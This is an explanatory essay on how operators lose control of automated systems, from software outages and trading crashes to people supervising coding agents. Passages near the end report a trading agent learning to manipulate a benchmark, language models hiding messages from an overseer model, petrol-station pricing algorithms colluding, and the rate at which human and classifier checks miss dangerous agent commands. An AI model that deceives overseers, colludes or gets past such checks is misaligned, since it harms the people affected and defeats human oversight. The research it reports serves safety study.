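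CrowdStrike's update put new machines at risk for only 78 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that it affected computers that received it before 05:27. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. Many belonged to organisations that ran critical services, including airlines, banks and hospitals.

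The update hit an average of about 109,000 computers a minute. If the rate was steady, withdrawing the file after ten minutes would have spared about 7.4 million computers. A staged release, which sends an update to a few machines first, could have limited the number affected without such a fast reaction.

Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update file did not remove it from computers that already had it. Many of these crashed each time they started, before they could download a corrected version. The standard repair was to start the computer in Windows' safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that someone had to do this on each computer unless an organisation's administrators could automate it. Repairing all 8.5 million by hand, at ten minutes each, would have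 taken about 1.4 million hours.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows sensors (copies of Falcon) were online by the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, compared with the week before the update. The figure was about 99 per cent, within the normal weekly variation, on 29 July, nearly 11 days after the update. That was about 200 times as long as CrowdStrike had taken to withdraw the file. The percentages overstate how quickly the affected computers recovered, because they include computers that the update never affected.

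### Losses of control or ordinary faults?

The three outages began with a timing error, a flawed file and a badly chosen command, all familiar kinds of mistake. None of the software had aims of its own, and engineers eventually repaired everything with ordinary methods. One could reasonably call these outages faults and say that "loss of control" only makes them sound more sinister. Farahbakhsh and colleagues support part of this view. They start from the principle that every failure stems from a fault, and they trace metastable failures to a fault in how a system's parts fit together. If designers can find and correct that fault beforehand, a metastable failure is a subtle but ordinary engineering defect.

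Huang and colleagues argue instead that no particular bug or broken part is the root cause of a metastable failure, which emerges from design choices that make a system efficient in normal conditions. A bug may be the trigger, but fixing it will not restore the service. This supports the other reading, that the outages are control-loop failures like those of the stuck thermostat and Wiener's bottle factory. In a related criticism, Brooker's (2021) review of Bronson and colleagues' paper said it overstated the novelty of a problem already well known in the study of control systems.

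Ordinary faults started the outages but don't explain why they continued. Between 2:25 and 4:14 a.m., AWS's engineers could not get the lease manager to work, even though they had already corrected the original error. Facebook's engineers knew what they wanted their network to do but could not control it remotely. These outages were losses of control in the sense used here, although they were temporary and had ordinary causes.

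The outages differ in what the operators lacked. *SoK* (Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes "control authority", the ability to intervene in time, from "response capacity", an organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure. Failures of oversight or decisions made at machine speed can erode control authority. The distinction also applies to these simpler systems. Facebook temporarily lost authority over its network. AWS could still limit and restart the lease manager, but it had not prepared a way to recover from the collapse. CrowdStrike had authority over its update service but not over the crashed computers, whose owners had to regain control of them one at a time.

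Almost every outage harms someone before engineers can act, so using the term this broadly is open to the objection that Stix and colleagues raised about AI misfires. A more informative test is whether the harm stops when operators undo its cause. If it does, the word "outage" usually describes the event well enough.

AWS's plans after its October 2025 outage address both the fault and the loss of control. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing error, which should prevent a repeat of the same accident. It also said it would test how the lease manager recovers and improve the limits on new work when queues grow in the system that distributes network settings. These two measures could shorten a future outage even if it has a different cause.

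## How can automated systems drive one another out of control?

AWS owned every program involved in its outage, so its engineers could eventually slow them all down. When programs with different owners form a feedback loop, there may be nobody who can see the whole loop or switch it off. Even if each program follows its rules, together they can produce a result that none of the owners wanted.

### The $23 million book about flies

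In 2011 a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers also offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If P is bordeebook's price after one round, its price after the next is:

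P(next) = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P ≈ 1.268 × P

Both prices therefore rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. At the end of his second day of watching, Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Applying the formula eight more times gives a price within about $50 of the 18 April peak of $23,698,655.93.

Both rules made some commercial sense. The seller profnath probably had a copy and wanted it to be slightly cheaper than any other. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. It had better customer feedback, so it could hope to sell at a higher price, then buy profnath's copy and pass it on at a profit.

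On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. From these lower prices, the loop would have needed about 51 rounds to reach its peak again. If the original climb had started near the same prices and they had changed once a day, both sellers had ignored them for about seven weeks.

The prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If it had been below 1, both prices would have fallen towards zero, which is no better for a seller. If it had been exactly 1, the prices would have stayed where they were, and nothing would have corrected a mistake.

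To return to a sensible price after a disturbance, the loop needs an anchor that doesn't depend on the rival, such as the cost of obtaining the book. Suppose bordeebook had charged $60 plus half of profnath's price:

P(next) = 60 + 0.499 × P

This price settles at 60/(1 − 0.499), or about $120. If someone mistyped it as $1 million, the error would halve every day and be less than a dollar after 20 days. A price ceiling is a cruder remedy. A limit of $500 would have stopped the rise even if no one was watching, but both copies would have stayed at about $500 until someone corrected them.

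Eisen doubted that he had stumbled on the only example, and noted that a loop with more than two sellers would be harder to recognise. He and his friends also began thinking of ways to exploit sellers whose prices they could predict to five digits.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents that arise from interactions rather than from a single serious fault. He called them "normal accidents" because he thought certain systems were bound to have them eventually. These systems have complex interactions, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that the parts are connected so directly that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. The booksellers' loop had surprising interactions but was loosely coupled, since either seller had most of a day to intervene in each round.

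The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979, which Scharre retells from Perrow's book. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

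All this took 13 seconds. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion. Each fault was simple and preventable by itself, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations object that such accidents are not inevitable. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run complex, tightly coupled operations for years with few disasters. They credit constant training, backup systems, close attention to small errors and a willingness to let junior staff stop the work.

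The two views can be reconciled. If 400 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one accident over ten years is 98 per cent. If better practice makes each plant ten times safer, that chance falls to 33 per cent, but it keeps rising for as long as the plants run. Scharre accepts that the organisations behind the best-known accidents were not careless, and that nuclear and airline accidents are rare. Perrow's claim is hard to disprove, because a system without accidents may not have run long enough to have one.

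The objection is weaker when the interacting systems have different owners. An aircraft carrier's crew can train together and change its procedures, but two booksellers or thousands of competing traders have no shared organization through which to do this.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading systems on American financial markets were much more tightly coupled than the booksellers' loop. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate futures and securities. The details here come mainly from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

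Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By then, offers to buy them had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This program sold that many in 20 minutes.

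The volume rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon started selling too. Their trades added to the volume, and the mutual fund's program responded by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If traders passed the same contracts around ten times as often, it would aim to sell 9,000, even if no new buyer had appeared.

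Something like this happened in the worst seconds, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato, because the traders were rapidly passing contracts back and forth. The price fell by 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1 per cent of their morning level.

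At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, CME Group, said in Senate testimony that the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Over the next 23 minutes it gained 6.4 per cent, more than reversing the 5.1 per cent fall of the previous 13 minutes.

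The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so in less than six minutes while the price was rising. The sale alone therefore can't explain the collapse, because once buyers had returned, the market absorbed the larger part of the sale at a faster rate.

### When every firm pauses at once

The fall had already spread to the stock market. Some traders bought E-Minis while selling shares or funds that tracked the same index, to profit from small price gaps between them. This normally keeps prices in the two markets aligned, but on 6 May it carried the selling from one to the other.

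Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but many of them normally stood ready to buy, and when they stopped together, sellers of some shares found almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price then matched "stub quotes", token offers that firms post far from the market price because they must always quote something. Some shares traded for a penny, and others for $100,000.

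Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their earlier level. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled these trades that evening. More than 98 per cent of shares traded that afternoon had stayed within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. The Dow Jones index, which had been down nearly 1,000 points, closed down 348.

The two kinds of pause had opposite effects. The exchange paused all trading in one market for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return while no one could sell. The firms each paused on their own while the market stayed open, which removed buyers but not sellers. Individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover.

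One recovery isn't enough to prove that the five-second pause caused it. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets, but it had an interest in praising its own safeguard. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares.

### Disputes over what caused the crash

Critics soon disputed the regulators' account. Eric Hunsader, the head of the market-data company Nanex, told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the mutual fund's program was a red herring. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market. An enforcement official at the CFTC said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Scharre calls such manipulation "behavioural hacking" because it exploits the predictable responses of other people's programs, much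 as Eisen's friends imagined doing to the booksellers.

High-frequency traders took much of the public blame. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used confidential records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May and concluded that these traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. They were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. This speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds in calm conditions, but when prices are already falling steeply, it can deepen the fall and push everyone to trade faster.

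This confirms the official account less strongly than it seems to, because the regulators based their description of the trigger partly on an early draft of the same research. Kirilenko and colleagues also could not directly measure the cost that fast traders imposed on market makers, because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data.

Scharre thinks several causes probably combined, as in other normal accidents. The accounts he compares agree that automated trading made the crash worse, but they disagree about which sales started it. Regulators need to know that to assign blame. It matters less for control, because the fall at 2:45 was far too fast for anyone to interrupt, whoever started it.

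### Could a war escalate in the same way?

Scharre uses the Flash Crash as a warning about autonomous weapons, and people often call the military version a "flash war". Rival armed forces, like rival traders, keep their algorithms secret, so neither side can test how its systems will interact with the other's. Both sides have reasons to act quickly on incomplete information. An enemy may also deliberately provoke a response it has learned to predict.

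The booksellers' formula shows roughly how attacks between automated systems can escalate. Suppose each side's systems answer an attack with one 1.2 times as strong. One full exchange multiplies the violence by 1.44, and five multiply it by about six. If one side instead answers at 0.7 times the strength and the other at 1.3 times, each exchange multiplies the violence by 0.91 and the fighting dies down. One side's restraint can therefore stabilise the exchange if it outweighs the other side's escalation.

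Regulators and exchanges can halt stock trading for everyone, but in war, Scharre writes, there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". Governments can telephone each other, but he points out that a country that had launched missiles would be unlikely to admit it, so other governments could put little trust in a denial. Exchanges were also able to cancel the most absurd trades of 6 May, whereas an attack that has killed people can't be undone.

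Scharre extrapolates from markets and offers no case of autonomous weapons escalating a conflict by themselves. He wrote in 2016 that such weapons generally did not exist yet. Aircraft and missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets, so people have more time to intervene than traders do. Autonomous weapons also have limited ammunition, and a government can refuse to give them authority to retaliate. The comparison with markets seems strongest for cyberattacks, which can happen as fast as trades, and for systems that commanders have authorised in advance to return fire.

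Even systems that only advise people could speed up a conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that groups of AI agents already recommend actions to battlefield commanders, whose approval may be only a formality if they have to answer within seconds.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats runaway interactions as a form of "accidental" loss of control. In one scenario, automated systems compete for energy or money and exhaust the supply before people can intervene. Gruetzemacher argues that such incidents, unlike those in which an AI deliberately resists its operators, end once someone breaks the connection between the systems. His framework is conceptual, and the Flash Crash only partly supports it. The E-Mini recovered after a five-second pause in trading, but individual shares did not recover immediately. Breaking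 the connection might also fail to end a war, because people on both sides might want to continue a fight that their machines had started.

### Experiments with interacting AI agents

Trading programs interact through prices and orders, but AI agents built on language models can also interact through conversation, shared tools and physical actions. Hammond and colleagues warn that developers test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will increasingly encounter one another. To show why this matters, they simulated cars making way for an emergency vehicle.

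Researchers trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles. They trained another on Indian rules, which they described as requiring drivers to pull over to the left. A separate model described images of the road to both copies, and each then chose what its car should do. The specialised pair failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, while unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40.

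The experiment was small, and its design made failure likely because the two models had learned incompatible rules. But each rule works well on a road where everyone follows it, so testing either model alone could have missed the problem. GPT-3.5 was also far weaker than the models of 2026. Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with the same goal to become rarer as AI improves, partly because one agent can announce its plan and the others can follow. Announcing a plan may not help when agents have to decide in a split second.

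They are less optimistic about agents with conflicting goals, where greater ability could make the outcome worse. In one study they cite, researchers trained a simulated trading agent only to maximise its profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about market conditions.

Agents can also cooperate when people want them to compete or to check one another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and others in which one language model had to hide a message in ordinary-looking text. A second model had to recover the message while an equally capable overseer watched for anything suspicious. GPT-4 got messages through undetected 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 16 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The two communicating models succeeded significantly more often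 when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so these results measure the models' ability to do so and provide little evidence of whether agents would do it unprompted. But the results suggest that using one AI to monitor others becomes less reliable if the others can communicate secretly. *Colosseum* (2026) addresses the related problem of auditing agents for collusion when they are supposed to work together.

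The best evidence of unprompted collusion comes from much simpler systems in a real market. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations which strongly suggests that the stations' pricing algorithms adapted to one another in a way that kept prices high. Motorists paid more, although the station owners may never have agreed on prices. This kind of loop could last much longer than the one Eisen found, because a slightly high petrol price gives drivers no reason to suspect a mistake, unlike a $23 million price for a book.

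## Why do human supervisors often step in too late?

The booksellers' prices climbed for weeks because nobody was checking them. But even supervisors who are present, qualified and trying to help can step in too late. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge traced much of this problem to how designers divide work between people and machines.

Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who see people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator to wait for something to go wrong and then deal with it. They leave these tasks to a person only because nobody knows how to automate them, so the tasks include the hardest parts of the job.

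Automation also takes away the practice that operators need for those parts. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle it like a beginner. They also take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

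Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over an automated plant within seconds must decide what to do with very little information.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Some managers tried to keep operators alert by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

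A company may install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. Bainbridge called supervising such a computer "an impossible task", since the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for other evidence or weighing it properly. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found this bias in a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999. People with a usually reliable computer aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

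Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions, so participants had reason to look further.

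They fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 usable attempts (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they had missed an error as when they had fixed one, so asking supervisors whether they were sure would have done little to identify the missed errors.

Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although there were only seven people in the first group and six in the second. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many errors people fixed, so people can apparently get used to delegating work without getting better at checking it.

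In earlier interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people checked less when little was at stake or when the AI had done well before. Checking less can be a sensible use of time, but past success is weak evidence of how the AI will handle an unusual case, and several people did not notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong.

### The blackout of August 2003

A software fault disabled the control-room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, at 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003. The operators could still see measurements from the grid on their screens, but nothing alerted them when a line failed. They didn't know the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was working normally.

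Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Other companies telephoned about signs of trouble, but the operators discounted the calls because their own system had reported nothing. Technicians had received an automatic message about a failed computer and restarted it at 3:08, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The organisation overseeing the regional grid could not make up for the missing alarms because its own analysis software was out of use for much of the afternoon. This was partly because someone had switched off the software's automatic updates during a repair and forgotten to switch them back on.

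At about 3:42 an operator told the technicians that the alarms were not working. Just before 4:06 another major line shut down, and the failure spread too fast for anyone to stop. Within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

The operators could see individual readings, but without alarms they had little reason to look at the ones that mattered. They could not understand the situation because they trusted a warning system that had failed without any sign. The joint American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout estimated that the operators could have prevented it by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last line failed. This would have meant deliberately blacking out many of their own customers, which is a hard decision for anyone who believes the grid is healthy.

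The operators had nearly two hours after the alarms failed, and an hour after the first of the three lines shut down. They spent most of that time unaware that the alarms had failed, which left them 24 minutes to work out the state of the grid and make that decision. Bainbridge had recommended "alarms on alarms" for this kind of failure 20 years earlier.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

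A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot computer had classified the descending aircraft as a radar-homing missile like the HARM. The computer's rules for recognising such missiles were broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The battery also received no valid identification signal from the Tornado, probably because of a fault on the aircraft.

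The battery's crew saw a symbol on a screen, labelled as a missile heading towards them, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, which made it harder to compare the symbol with what other units could see. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. They could have held their fire, but if the computer was right, the missile would hit them.

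The computer's label was less reliable than it seemed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that during the campaign coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If every flight passed within range of a battery and the system mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine genuine ones, so about 82 per cent of its missile warnings would be wrong. The real proportion is unknown, but even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

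The board found that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. This approach makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal, but Iraq fired few missiles. Human approval of each attack, which Scharre describes as a natural fail-safe, gave the Tornado little protection because the people approving the shot relied on the same mistaken classification as the machine.

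### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), a function designed to push the nose down in certain unusual conditions. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018 the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded by tilting the aircraft's tail surface for up to nine seconds at a time, which pushed the nose down. The captain could counter this with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released them. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did so less effectively. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 MCAS responded to another false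 reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

The Lion Air pilots could see conflicting speed and altitude readings and feel the control column shaking to warn of a stall, but no cockpit message showed that MCAS was moving the tail. A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft, because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional display. The pilots also could not work out the cause from what they had learned, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

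The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail surface. Another crew had used them on the same aircraft the evening before and landed safely. But a pilot first had to recognise the problem among several simultaneous warnings. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. According to a US congressional investigation, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

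After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded pilots about the switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but then had to move the tail surface by turning a wheel by hand. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel extremely difficult to turn. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. By that point, the switches could no longer help them regain control.

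Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew's actions mattered. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to these actions, including the decision to leave the engines at take-off power, which raised the speed. Better handling might have saved the aircraft, but the design relied on pilots to diagnose an unfamiliar fault almost immediately. Bainbridge thought this was the task in an automated system that people were least prepared for.

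### How people supervise AI agents

Coding agents have given many software developers a similar supervisory job. An agent writes code and runs commands that can delete files or send data elsewhere. A developer who approves each command is in the loop, while one who lets the agent carry on and interrupts if necessary is on the loop.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen above 40 per cent. Fairly new users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, where a turn is the work it does between one user message and the next. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns.

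Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for moments when they need to intervene. The Decoder emphasises that these users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, since interruptions nearly double but experienced users still leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up earlier, so the figures don't prove that experience changed anyone's behaviour.

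Interruptions do not measure how well people catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions also reflect only what users noticed, so they cannot be used to count the problems users missed.

Independent data from Stanford show a similar rate of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, and objected to or corrected the agent's work after another 45.7 per cent. The developers objected often, but mostly after the agent had finished. That may be early enough to fix code before anyone uses it, but too late to stop the agent deleting a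 database.

Studies disagree about how often agents ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked questions, which it did in only about 3 per cent of its turns. The users in the Baumann study were early adopters who worked in public, and may not be typical. Until someone explains the difference, it would be unwise to count on agents to ask when they are unsure.

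### What happens when an agent asks permission?

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval and 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users seem to give plans more thought, although the low rejection rate for single actions doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of those requests are probably harmless.

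Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers rejected it only 13.6 per cent of the time. An automatic check, which uses an AI classifier to review each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

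| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automatic check alone would have stopped 937 commands, and adding the testers' review would have stopped only six more. The testers also became less careful over time, rejecting about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

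The experiment probably exaggerates the weakness of human review somewhat, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it made the automatic check the default. But the testers' attention fell during a session, as Bainbridge described, and a large difference would remain even if developers were three times as careful with their own work.

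Developers report similar habits outside experiments. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the finished code can't reveal every harmful action, because a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

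Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others did. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful, though heavy users may be more likely both to hear of incidents and to approve requests quickly. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they approved requests without much thought because they were in a hurry. Another said that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of using it.

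### What helps, and what it costs

Practice and feedback can improve supervision. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen their results. Some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the tasks. Careful work also took longer. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the extra time presumably went on fixing the error.

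Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Both cost money, and a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice in normal work.

Designers can also make failures more obvious. Bainbridge warned that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to manage. Visible warnings attract attention, but the effect may not last. Participants in the coding experiment fixed half of the hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though this comparison covers few errors. Adding more warnings is not a simple answer, because a control room full of flashing lights confuses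 people.

People may take each decision more seriously if they are asked to make fewer. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has. In its survey of 21 experienced users, 11 preferred to check the work at important milestones. Correction then takes longer, because an agent that goes wrong just after one milestone can continue until the next. Wu and colleagues found that reliability alone would not persuade many developers to give agents more freedom. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that people could undo.

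An automatic check doesn't get tired, but it still leaves some decisions to people. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that Anthropic's check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A person who has got out of the habit of reviewing commands then has to judge the ones that gave the check the most trouble. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

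Bainbridge thought that no amount of training would make a human supervisor fast enough to handle a failure that develops within seconds. The system would need a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She wrote that nobody should build the system if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

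## How does greater autonomy change the risk?

A user who stops approving an AI agent's commands gives it more autonomy without making it any more capable. The same user might also leave it to work for longer, let it into more systems or run many copies of it. These choices affect different parts of the damage formula:

damage = copies × min [ rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act), cap ]

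When agents work unattended for longer or need fewer approvals, people take longer to notice a problem. Wider permissions raise the cap on the harm an agent can do, and often increase the harm from each action. Running more copies multiplies the total harm. Agents also behave less predictably than older software. This mostly adds to the time people take to decide on a response, because they first have to work out what the agent is doing.

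### Longer unattended work

Suppose an agent acts every three seconds and a person reviews its work every 30 minutes. It takes 600 actions between reviews. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a serious error, the chance of at least one error before the next review is:

1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45 per cent

The error rate is only an assumption, but the same calculation shows how much depends on the time between reviews:

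| Time between reviews | Actions | Chance of at least one serious error | Average wait from an error to the next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 | 10% | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 45% | 15 minutes |
| 2 hours | 2,400 | 91% | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 9,600 | Over 99.9% | 4 hours |

To keep the chance below 1 per cent with reviews every half hour, the agent would have to make no more than about one serious error in 60,000 actions.

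A more reliable agent is not necessarily safer, because people may review it less often. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors but people review it every five hours instead of every half hour, it still has a 45 per cent chance of making an error between reviews. The error then goes unnoticed for an average of two and a half hours instead of 15 minutes.

The calculation treats errors as independent, but an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably make several related ones. If the average number of errors stays the same, this clustering makes error-free half hours more common, but the half hours with errors contain more of them on average.

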